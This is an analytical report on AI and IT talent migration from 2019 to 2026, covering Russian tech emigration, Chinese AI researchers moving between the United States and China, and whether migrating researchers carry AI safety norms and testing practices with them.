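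The arrivals helped these economies immediately, and The Bell credits them with the double-digit growth of Georgia and Armenia in 2022. But a developer who lives in Yerevan and works remotely for a company in Moscow or Berlin spends money in Armenia without necessarily passing on skills to Armenian colleagues. Lasting gains depend more on companies that open offices and hire local people. Cyprus was well placed to attract such companies because company owners were moving there, while ordinary employees mostly stayed in visa-free countries, according to The Bell.

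Georgia, Armenia and Serbia were again the most popular destinations in 2026, according to Meduza's *Russians are leaving the country again amid fears of another mobilization* (2026). Rumours of a new call-up and restrictions on the internet had prompted more departures that summer. ABC News' *Russians are still fleeing abroad, citing fears of a new mobilization* (2026) describes a much smaller exodus than in 2022, though one group that helps emigrants received almost eight times as many enquiries in August as in May. One of those leaving, a digital marketer, had already emigrated in 2022 and returned.

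### How many returned?

In April 2024 the digital ministry announced that two thirds of the IT specialists who left in 2022, or about 66,000 people, had returned. This would leave roughly 34,000 abroad. The Moscow Times (2024) cited an estimate that more than half of those who had left since the invasion were still away. In 2025 a state academy in Moscow estimated that only 10 percent of all emigrants had returned, according to a press report that Balabanova and Lazenkova cite.

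In their own survey, about 13 percent of those who had ever left were back in Russia. That is probably too low, because people tend to stop reading relocation channels once they are home. The ministry's figure is probably too high, because the ministry had an interest in showing that its policies worked. A member of parliament went further, claiming that 70 percent of all emigrants had come back, but gave no data (The Moscow Times, *В Госдуме заявили, что 70% уехавших из России после войны вернулись обратно*, 2026). The real share for IT workers could be anywhere between these extremes.

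By 2026, some of the Russians who emigrated during the war had found a permanent home, some had lived in several countries without settling, and others had returned. Margarita Zavadskaya, a political scientist who helped found a research project on Russian emigration, discusses their lives in Meduza's *Four years after Russia’s wartime exodus began, another wave may be starting* (2026).

### Benefits for staying, penalties for leaving

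Within days of invading Ukraine, Russia began offering benefits to IT workers and their employers. It passed most of these benefits into law, but few of the proposed penalties for working from abroad.

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No profit tax for accredited IT companies | In force from 2022 to 2024, then a rate of 5% |
| Cheap mortgages for IT workers | In force from spring 2022; no longer available in Moscow or St Petersburg from August 2024 |
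| Deferment of compulsory military service | In force from spring 2022 for young graduates at accredited companies |
| Exemption from mobilisation | Available from late September 2022, after the call-up had begun |
| Higher income tax on remote workers abroad | From 2024, ordinary rates of 13% or 15%, instead of the 30% first planned |
| General ban on remote work from abroad | Under discussion from December 2022, then stalled |
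| Free flights home | Before parliament in early 2023; no return programme in place by April 2024 |

The ban stalled partly because the digital ministry opposed it. EWDN reports that Shadayev would consider restrictions only for people who worked on government systems. If 80,000 emigrants were still working for Russian companies, a ban would have forced them to return or find a foreign employer, and many would have chosen the foreign employer. Some companies imposed their own limits and also risked losing workers to foreign employers.

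Nobody has properly measured the effect of the benefits. In Balabanova and Lazenkova's survey, 36 percent of those who had stayed named deferment or exemption from service as one reason. Among emigrants, only 17 percent listed safety guarantees and exemption from the army as something that might bring them back, while 70 percent listed political change and 49 percent the end of the war. Deferment therefore seems more effective for persuading people to stay than for persuading emigrants to return. The IT workforce grew in 2023, but this doesn't show that the benefits worked, because wages were also rising fast.

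The deferment had an age limit, so a better test would compare developers just under the limit with those just over it. If the deferment kept people in Russia, the younger group should have left less often, unless fear of mobilisation affected the two groups differently.

Under a law of April 2023, Russian men who receive a military summons may not leave the country until they report. The ban also applies to summoned programmers who have lost their deferment, for example by resigning from an accredited company. Russia has not barred software workers as a group from leaving, though China can now bar some of its AI specialists.

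### Yandex, divided in two

Companies as well as individuals left. Wargaming, which makes the game *World of Tanks*, closed its Minsk studio in 2022, and JetBrains, a Prague company that makes widely used programming tools, ended its research in Russia. Both moved staff abroad in groups, which may preserve the shared skill that Soviet weapons specialists lost when they moved individually.

The most important case for AI is Yandex, which ran Russia's leading search engine and much of the country's taxi and delivery business. Its Dutch parent company sold shares in New York. In July 2024 the parent finished selling the Russian business to Russian investors for a little over $5 billion. The price was well below market value because the Russian government required departing foreign owners to sell at a steep discount.

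The parent kept four smaller businesses outside Russia, which worked on cloud computing for AI, data for training models, self-driving cars and online education. Together they had about 1,300 employees and a data centre in Finland. Many of the engineers had left Russia in 2022. The parent renamed itself Nebius and concentrated on renting out computing power for AI. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion.

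More than 20,000 people stayed with the Russian company, which also kept the search engine and the Yandex name but could not legally buy the best chips. Nebius was allowed to buy them, and it had cash from the sale and a small group of experienced engineers.

Nebius's success shows that a relocated team can build a large business quickly when it has money and equipment. It doesn't show how much the team contributed, because investors were putting large sums into AI computing at the time and other companies grew fast without any Yandex engineers. Nebius and the Russian half of Yandex also do different work, so comparing their revenues doesn't measure how much the departures hurt Russia.

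### Russian AI after the departures

Russia's two best-known AI chatbots appeared after the exodus. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, introduced GigaChat in April 2023, and Yandex introduced YandexGPT a month later. Both companies have since built larger models, but neither rivals the leading American or Chinese laboratories. Yandex trained a 2025 version of YandexGPT starting from the published weights of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. This required less computing power and less work from people who know how to train a model from scratch.

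The departures coincided with other problems for Russian companies. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, and the chipmaker Nvidia stopped selling there soon afterwards. Russian companies could still get some chips through intermediaries, but this was harder and more expensive. Foreign customers and investors also withdrew. If Russian AI fell behind after 2022, the reason could be the departures, the chip shortage, or the loss of foreign customers and investment.

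In 2023 the digital ministry estimated that Russia lacked 500,000 to 700,000 IT specialists. Even if all 100,000 emigrants had stayed away and stopped working for Russia, they would have accounted for roughly 14 to 20 percent of the shortage. If two thirds had returned, as the ministry claims, the share would be roughly 5 to 7 percent. Most of the shortage must have had other causes, such as the need to replace Western software.

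Ordinary software, which needs few advanced chips, has also held up. www1.ru's *Russian software is on the rise again* (2026) reports that the domestic market grew by 21 percent in 2025 and that exports of computer services have begun to rise again after several years of decline. This growth suggests that shortages of chips and money have held back Russian AI more than a general shortage of programmers has, since that should have hurt ordinary software too.

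This argument is weaker for the few people who know how to train the largest models. None of the emigrant counts identifies them, and a laboratory could lose its five best without a visible change in a workforce of 857,000.

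## 2019 to 2026: AI researchers moving between China and the United States

In 2019 commentators worried that China was losing its AI researchers to the United States. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* called this a brain drain. By then, the number of authors with undergraduate degrees from China at a leading AI conference had grown nearly tenfold in ten years. By 2026 Americans worried that Chinese researchers were going home or no longer coming. The counts give some support to both views. Nearly nine in ten of the Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025, but by then more of the world's leading AI researchers worked in China than in the United States.

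Most of these counts are based on researchers who published at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, took this approach in its Global AI Talent Tracker and used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. Of the 675 researchers in its 2019 sample, 29 percent had first degrees from China and 20 percent from the United States, but only 11 percent worked in China and 59 percent in the United States.

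### A hundred researchers, six years later

Of those 675 authors, 100 had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found that 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. With only 100 people, the true staying rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent from chance alone, but even 79 percent would be far from a mass return.

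Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or postdoctoral research. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Counting researchers may understate what China gained, because it gives each of these ten the same weight as a junior colleague who stayed.

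### The authors of 2025

The follow-up left out anyone who entered the field after 2019, but two later counts include them. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) took a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and traced the education of their almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang covered more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026).

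| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 37% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 68% | 69% |

The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the 2022 figures come from the Carnegie count. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share in 2022 at 42 percent, compared with 46 percent in the Carnegie count, so a difference of a few points in this table may reflect only a difference in counting methods.

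The two estimates for 2025 are almost identical for the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China, but differ by six percentage points for the share of all authors who were educated there. The difference may come from Ma and Yang's use of career histories from OpenReview, a paper submission website. Researchers enter their own histories there (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). If people educated in China fill in their histories more fully than others, the Carnegie count will include too many of them.

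China's share of the workforce rose between 2022 and 2025 because more NeurIPS authors had first degrees from Chinese universities and more of those graduates worked in China. The share of authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 46 to 57 percent, and the share of those graduates working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent. Together, these changes raised the share of all authors who had Chinese first degrees and worked in China from 26 to 39 percent. Either change alone would have raised it to about 32 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from Chinese universities producing a larger share of the authors, rather than from anyone's choice of country.

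The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures compare where people took their first degrees with where they work now, so they don't measure movement during 2025. A professor who left China in 1995 counts the same as a student who left in 2023. China can therefore show a large net loss even in a year when more researchers arrive than leave.

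Very few AI researchers move to China from elsewhere. For every American-educated author working in China, 30 Chinese-educated authors worked in the United States, compared with 46 in 2022. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreign researchers large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But the Carnegie totals imply that only about 100 of the roughly 4,200 authors working in China earned their first degrees abroad.

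### What the conference misses

NeurIPS is a less reliable guide to talent than it used to be. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers now work for secretive companies. Both tendencies raise China's share at NeurIPS even when no researchers move between countries.

When researchers abroad join companies that publish little, the share who have returned to China can appear to rise even if nobody has moved. In 2019, 12 percent of Chinese-educated authors with graduate degrees from abroad were working in China, and by 2025 the share was 28 percent. Suppose 100 such people published in 2019, 12 of them working in China and 88 abroad. If half of the 88 then stopped publishing because they had joined such companies, the conference would list 12 returnees and 44 emigrants, and the share of returnees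 would rise to 21 percent. The real increase is probably smaller than the published one, but only a very large drop in publishing by researchers abroad could explain all of it.

The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. But students make up 47 percent of the researchers in China, compared with about 30 percent in the West, so the gap in experienced researchers is narrower.

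Company staff lists give some information about who works at the secretive laboratories. The Economist looked up 483 people who had contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of them in marketing or design, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. At American institutions that published at NeurIPS, about 35 percent of authors had a first degree from a Chinese institution. OpenAI may employ a smaller share of Chinese-educated researchers than American universities do, or the difference may be due to the non-researchers on its list.

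### How most can stay while more return

An invented example with three groups shows how the two sets of findings fit together. The groups are researchers settled in the United States, researchers finishing doctorates there, and new graduates in China deciding where to go.

| In one year | At the start | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers settled in the United States | 1,000 | 1,800 |
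| Settled researchers who return | 20 (2%) | 36 (2%) |
| Chinese students finishing US doctorates | 200 | 200 |
| New doctors who return | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
| All returns | 40 | 86 |
| New graduates in China who want a research career | 400 | 600 |
| New graduates who leave for the United States | 200 (50%) | 150 (25%) |

Settled researchers are no more likely to leave the United States in 2026 than in 2019. If 2 percent left each year, 89 of every 100 would still be there after six years, close to the 87 that Sheehan and Zhuang found. Returns to China nevertheless more than double, partly because there are more emigrants who could return and partly because new PhD graduates are more likely to return than older researchers. Fewer graduates leave China than before, but they still outnumber those who return.

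The example also shows why American laboratories can depend more on Chinese-educated researchers even while attracting a smaller share of them. Such researchers made up 27 percent of the NeurIPS authors at US institutions in 2019 and about 35 percent in 2025. Most of those who arrived in earlier years are still at work, so a fall in arrivals reduces the total only slowly.

National figures for students of all subjects can be misread in a similar way. In 2025, 570,600 students left China and 535,600 returned, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. That is 94 returns for every 100 departures, up from 82.5 in 2019. The ratio rose because departures fell by 19 percent over those years, while returns fell by only about 8 percent.

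### Visas and suspicion

American policy gave Chinese researchers several reasons to stay away. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that he considered part of China's military effort. The order remained in force after his first term, and in November 2026 Ma called for its repeal. From 2018, Chinese students also faced long delays renewing visas, and some told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had taken and searched their electronic devices or those of friends.

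The pressure increased in Trump's second term. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the US government began revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to the Chinese state. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its researchers' links with China. The administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A large AI company could pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but a start-up or a university might not.

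Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon (2026) in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. His breakdown by subject implies that it fell 29 percent, to about 266,000, by 2024–25. Mathematics and computer science was the largest field, with nearly 63,000 students.

The newest restrictions probably explain little of the change so far, because much of it came before Trump's second term. The share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who worked in China rose by about 20 points between 2019 and 2022, and by about 12 points between 2022 and 2025. Earlier visa restrictions may have contributed, but so may the pandemic border closures of 2020 and hiring by Chinese companies. Flynn and colleagues also found that Chinese students were turning away from American doctorates as early as 2016. A student who could not get a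 visa in 2025 might not publish at NeurIPS until 2028, so these counts do not yet show the effect of the recent measures.

### Jobs, pay and family

China meanwhile became a better place to do AI research. At NeurIPS 2025, ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and other Chinese companies had stands to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities. A Princeton student considering ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

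The Qiming Plan, a successor to the Thousand Talents programme, offers more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. Leading American AI companies pay far more, so the plan probably matters most to academics. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes a push from the United States and a pull from China, whose AI industry he calls "formidable". Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to keep them from leaving, which suggests they worry about losing staff to each other as well as to foreign employers.

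Family, as well as money and politics, influenced some moves. One researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined the Chinese company Z.ai because his wife was in China. Early-career returnees who spoke to The Economist mentioned being near their families as well as the strong job market, and some still thought America had the better research environment. These few interviews cannot show how common each motive is, but they suggest that easier visas would not have kept everyone in the United States.

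The best-known returnee is Yang Zhilin. He graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Facebook's and Google's AI laboratories. When his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive suggested that he work for Apple's Beijing office. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. By the summer of 2026 investors valued the company at $35 billion, and it has applied to list in Hong Kong. Yang was one of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, and he is a good example of how much a single return can matter. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

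Famous cases are a poor guide to the typical returnee, because few people write about those whose companies fail. One of their contemporaries told Bloomberg that some of the founders who returned have since given up and joined large companies, where they get a steady salary and more computing power.

### Who built DeepSeek's models?

The careers of DeepSeek's staff help show how much a leading Chinese laboratory depends on people who have worked abroad. Johnston and Zegart studied these careers for the Hoover Institution, starting with the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. In June 2026 they updated the study with two more papers, on the V3.2 and V4 models, which brought the total to 356 people. They traced each person's career through the institutions listed on their publications.

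They found affiliations for 271 people. Of these, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The share had been 55.2 percent a year earlier, so it hardly changed as the laboratory grew. Eighty, or 30 percent, had been affiliated with an American institution at some point.

Of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. Unless several of the other 21 have no recorded affiliation, these regular contributors have more foreign experience than the rest of DeepSeek's staff. But The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Both statements can be true, because a student may spend a year at a foreign laboratory without taking a degree there, and the two groups may include different people.

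Johnston and Zegart's data cannot support their view that so many contributors returned from the United States because it failed to retain them. They studied people who had written papers for a Chinese company, nearly all of whom would be expected to be in China, and left out everybody who had stayed with an American employer. The same problem affects their finding that most of the 13 contributors with at least five years in the United States had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 researchers is much better evidence about retention, because they chose the researchers before anyone knew where they would go.

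The DeepSeek study shows that China can staff a leading laboratory largely with people who never left. A stricter American visa policy would not have stopped them, and a more welcoming one would not have drawn most of them away. But people with purely Chinese careers may still have learned from abroad through their colleagues. A DeepSeek engineer who had never left Hangzhou, for example, could have learned from a colleague with ten years in California. Ru and colleagues found that, in other sciences, Chinese researchers did better work after they wrote papers with returnees.

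### What the United States gains and risks

Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that theft could hardly match a contribution of that size. He is probably right about theft by ordinary researchers, most of whom have little access to secrets. One person who copied the weights of a leading model could do much more damage, so an average across all researchers is a poor guide to the worst case.

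If Chinese AI researchers had never come to the United States, others would have taken some of their posts, so the country would have lost less than a third of its research output. Chinese AI researchers have probably displaced fewer people than the Soviet mathematicians did, because AI companies could expand, but nobody has measured this.

Simon argues that broad restrictions hurt the United States more than China, because American laboratories rely on foreign students and China will train more of its own if it has to. He favours tighter controls only in clearly sensitive fields. His evidence on how many Chinese graduates stay is strong, but he does not estimate who would have replaced them. Sensitive fields are also hard to define when the same training methods can be used for a chatbot and a weapon. The case against broad restrictions is still stronger for AI, since most Chinese researchers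 who settle in the United States remain there and those turned away can now find good work in China.

### Computing power

A researcher who leaves an American company for a Chinese one usually has less computing power, partly because the United States restricts exports of the best chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

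If an American team and a Chinese team each used a tenth of their respective sites, an experiment that took the American team a week would take the Chinese team about 14 weeks. The Chinese team could run a smaller experiment instead, but some faults appear only in large training runs, so its engineers would get less practice at fixing them. A shortage of chips therefore also slows the growth of tacit knowledge. This comparison covers only two sites and isn't an exact measure of the two countries' totals.

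Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than the gap in chips would suggest. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey, the two countries' best models differ in performance by about 2.7 percent. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ more on difficult work, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are still some months behind the leading American ones. But extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, so a team with good ideas can make up part of the difference.

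Skilled staff can partly substitute for chips. They helped DeepSeek get more out of the chips it had, but the same staff would very probably have built better models with ten times as many. Adding a hundred engineers without more chips might have helped little. In 2026, China seems to be limited more by a shortage of computing power than by any shortage of researchers.

### Ideas that travel without anyone moving

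Much of what AI researchers know is in papers that anyone can read. In 2015 Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. According to Nature, their paper is the most cited of this century. He now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind, but American laboratories could use his method before he moved.

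AI researchers in China and the United States have drawn less on each other's work than the two countries' output would suggest. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. It compared the number of joint papers and citations between each pair of countries with the number expected if countries with the same overall totals had chosen partners at random. Between China and the United States, both numbers grew, but they fell further below the random benchmark over time. The pattern may have changed since 2021, because the data end before Chinese companies began releasing their leading models. Researchers may also have read papers they didn't cite.

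Chinese companies now publish more about their best models than American companies do. American engineers can download Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, and many American start-ups build products on them, but engineers in China cannot download the leading American models or read how they were trained. The two directions of movement are therefore unequal. An American laboratory that hires someone from DeepSeek could already read much of what DeepSeek did, while a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Tencent may bring tacit knowledge that Tencent could not have obtained from any paper, even if she takes no documents and keeps her former employer's secrets.

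AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so losing an engineer who mainly writes code hurts them less than it did in 2019. Inventing new methods still depends more on people. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

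If later models match the judgement of the best human researchers, that judgement will become less scarce too. Laboratories' progress would then depend more on how many AI systems they could run as researchers at once, which requires chips. That would favour the United States even if every Chinese researcher there returned to China.

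## 2019 to 2026: whether AI researchers who move take safety practices with them

No published study seems to have measured AI researchers' views on safety, or their conduct at work, before and after they moved to another country. Counts of conference authors show where researchers work, but not how carefully they work. The evidence on safety norms comes from one-time surveys, the history of a few organisations and comparisons between a few laboratories.

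*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) used a method that would suit this question. It followed scholars who had moved abroad once and had careers of at least five years on either side of the move, and compared them with similar scholars who had not migrated. Before moving, the migrants, like the others, worked mainly with colleagues in their country of origin. Afterwards they worked mainly with colleagues in the host country. Emigrants therefore soon have new co-authors from whom they could pick up new norms, but the study covered only collaboration and citations.

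Research on other immigrants gives some reason to expect that norms change slowly. *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026) compares siblings who came to Britain at different ages. Its hypothesis is that those who arrive younger will take on British gender norms more deeply, because their attitudes are less settled. AI researchers usually arrive in their twenties or later. But people mostly learn from their employers whether to test a model before release, so age may matter less for professional norms than for beliefs about family life.

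### What AI researchers say about safety

In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and five co-authors surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About two thirds thought safety research deserved higher priority, compared with about half in a similar 2016 survey. A strong majority also wanted research institutions to review work for possible harms before publishing it.

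The respondents had a good deal of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, especially logistics.

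Some of these researchers had first degrees from China, but few respondents worked there, so most of the Chinese-educated respondents were emigrants. Without comparable answers from researchers in China, the survey cannot show whether emigrants differ from those who stayed, let alone whether any difference is due to who leaves or to living abroad.

The survey also dates from 2019, when hardly any laboratory tested its models for dangerous abilities before release, so respondents were giving opinions about a field of research rather than a practice they followed or skipped at work.

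The best evidence on people who had not yet left China comes from students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, Tsinghua and Peking, in April 2024. The students were optimistic about AI but wanted the government to control it.

| Statement or question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
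| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

American adults were more supportive of a pause than the Chinese students. In a 2023 poll that Corvino and Li cite, 51 percent supported one and 25 percent opposed it. This gap doesn't measure how elite students in the two countries differ, because the American poll covered the general public and Corvino and Li asked their questions about a year later. The Chinese students seemed more worried about the effects of AI on their own lives. About half said they worried little or not at all, compared with 72 percent of American adults.

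Some students may have given the answers they thought the authorities wanted. The survey was anonymous, but respondents supplied their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and their strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches official policy. But most Americans also favour regulation in polls, so the students may have answered sincerely.

Many of these students were about to decide whether to go abroad. Questioning them again a few years later, in China and elsewhere, would provide the missing comparison of answers before and after a move, but matching the two sets would be hard because the students were anonymous.

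Larger and newer surveys add little on migration. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,000 AI researchers named their biggest worry about AI, and only 3 percent gave existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, writes that the respondents worked in more than 90 countries. But AI Impacts, which organised a rival survey, notes in its *FAQ* that only 4 percent of the people invited responded, compared with 15 percent for its own 2023 survey, and that the team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite.

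The 3 percent figure also understates how many researchers take extreme risks seriously, because respondents could name only one concern, even if they worried about both extinction and surveillance. In a smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), more than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Comparing emigrants in one survey with researchers who stayed in another would therefore be a mistake, since a difference in wording can change the results far more than emigration plausibly would.

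Surveys of specialists in AI risk reach even fewer people in China. Of the 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 211 gave the region where they were based. Only 17 of those 211 (8 percent) were in Asia, which includes Japan, India and Singapore as well as China.

Interviews suggest that researchers' views on AI risk also vary with their type of employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them at leading AI companies or universities. Twenty listed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI abilities. A Chinese academic who joins an American AI company changes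 both country and type of employer. If she becomes more worried about fast progress, she might have become just as worried at a company in Beijing.

### Who built China's AI safety association

The origins of the organisation that now represents senior Chinese AI scientists abroad show how concern about extreme risks from AI has spread among them. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of experts with good connections abroad and in the Chinese government, several of whom had spent years in other countries.

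| Person | Experience abroad | Began or resumed work in China |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, computer scientist | Doctorates from Harvard and Illinois; professor at Princeton | 2004 |
| Xue Lan, policy scholar | Doctorate from Carnegie Mellon; taught at George Washington University | 1996 |
| Zhou Bowen, head of Shanghai AI Laboratory | More than a decade at IBM in the United States | 2017 |
| Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister | Studied in Britain; ambassador to Britain and Australia | Diplomat throughout |
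| Zeng Yi, AI researcher | Career mainly in China | Never emigrated |

Yao, Xue and Zhou left the United States before laboratories developed the practice of testing language models for dangerous abilities, so they can't have brought it home with them. They did bring fluent English, ties to foreign colleagues and a reputation that got them invited to meetings where others were working out such practices. Yao has become one of the most outspoken about AI's dangers, telling a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

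Zeng became just as involved without emigrating. He signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he has briefed the United Nations Security Council. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that fears AI will cause human extinction, collects public warnings by Chinese scientists. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and also made his career in China, wrote about machines more intelligent than people as early as 2015.

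*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of these scientists, finds it plausible that some of them want to be seen among the world's farsighted experts, but doubts that their warnings are mainly propaganda for foreigners. Most of the statements it draws on were in Chinese, and many were speeches to audiences in China.

Much of the contact took place at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023. Yao is one of the main conveners. The meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. Participants publish joint statements. One, agreed in Beijing in 2024, opposed letting any AI system copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another, in September 2024, called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

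Chinese officials issued a draft guide to AI emergencies three months later. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe this sequence in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, but the timing does not prove that the scientists influenced the government. China has planned for disasters under a single national framework since the early 2000s, and officials might have added AI to it anyway.

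Unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have also continued. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) describes discussions of loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. She works at Tsinghua and favours more cooperation, so she may emphasise agreement. People who volunteer for such talks are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

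The association has done little so far to change what Chinese laboratories do. In mid-2025 it had no separate staff or budget, and unlike its British counterpart, it did not test models. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to give China a voice in international discussions. Its Chinese name lists development before safety, the reverse of the order in English.

### Foreign methods in Chinese safety frameworks

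At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous abilities would lead them to take extra precautions. Among Chinese companies, only Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in February 2025. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance released its own commitments, whose 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards.

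Singer, Elmgren and Guest also wrote *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* for AI Frontiers. The article notes that the Chinese commitments closely follow the Seoul ones. It adds that by the second half of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, at the time or later, had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines", at which developers should add protections, and "red lines", at which they should restrict further development or release. For biological weapons, it recommends two published sets of test questions developed in the United States. The laboratory also published test results for Chinese and foreign models, from tests it ran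 partly with software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The laboratory could download the questions and the software, so the basic methods could spread without anyone emigrating. Interpreting the results still takes tacit knowledge, for example to judge whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the instructions were poor. Experienced testers who moved to China might therefore improve testing there.

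China's binding rules draw less on foreign safety methods. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, but the assessments focus on politically sensitive content. Compliance partly involves censorship, so a Chinese engineer who has spent years preparing models for assessment may have little experience testing them for dangerous abilities.

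### Laboratories led by returnees

If returnees bring safety norms home, the laboratories they lead should be more careful than those led by people who stayed. The few suitable cases show no clear pattern.

| Laboratory | Leader | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen, more than a decade in the United States | Published a risk framework and tests for dangerous abilities |
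| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, American doctorate | Published tests of whether Kimi K2 refused harmful requests |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Huang Tiejun, career in China | Little safety research |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, educated in China | Reportedly tested for dangerous abilities but did not publish the results |

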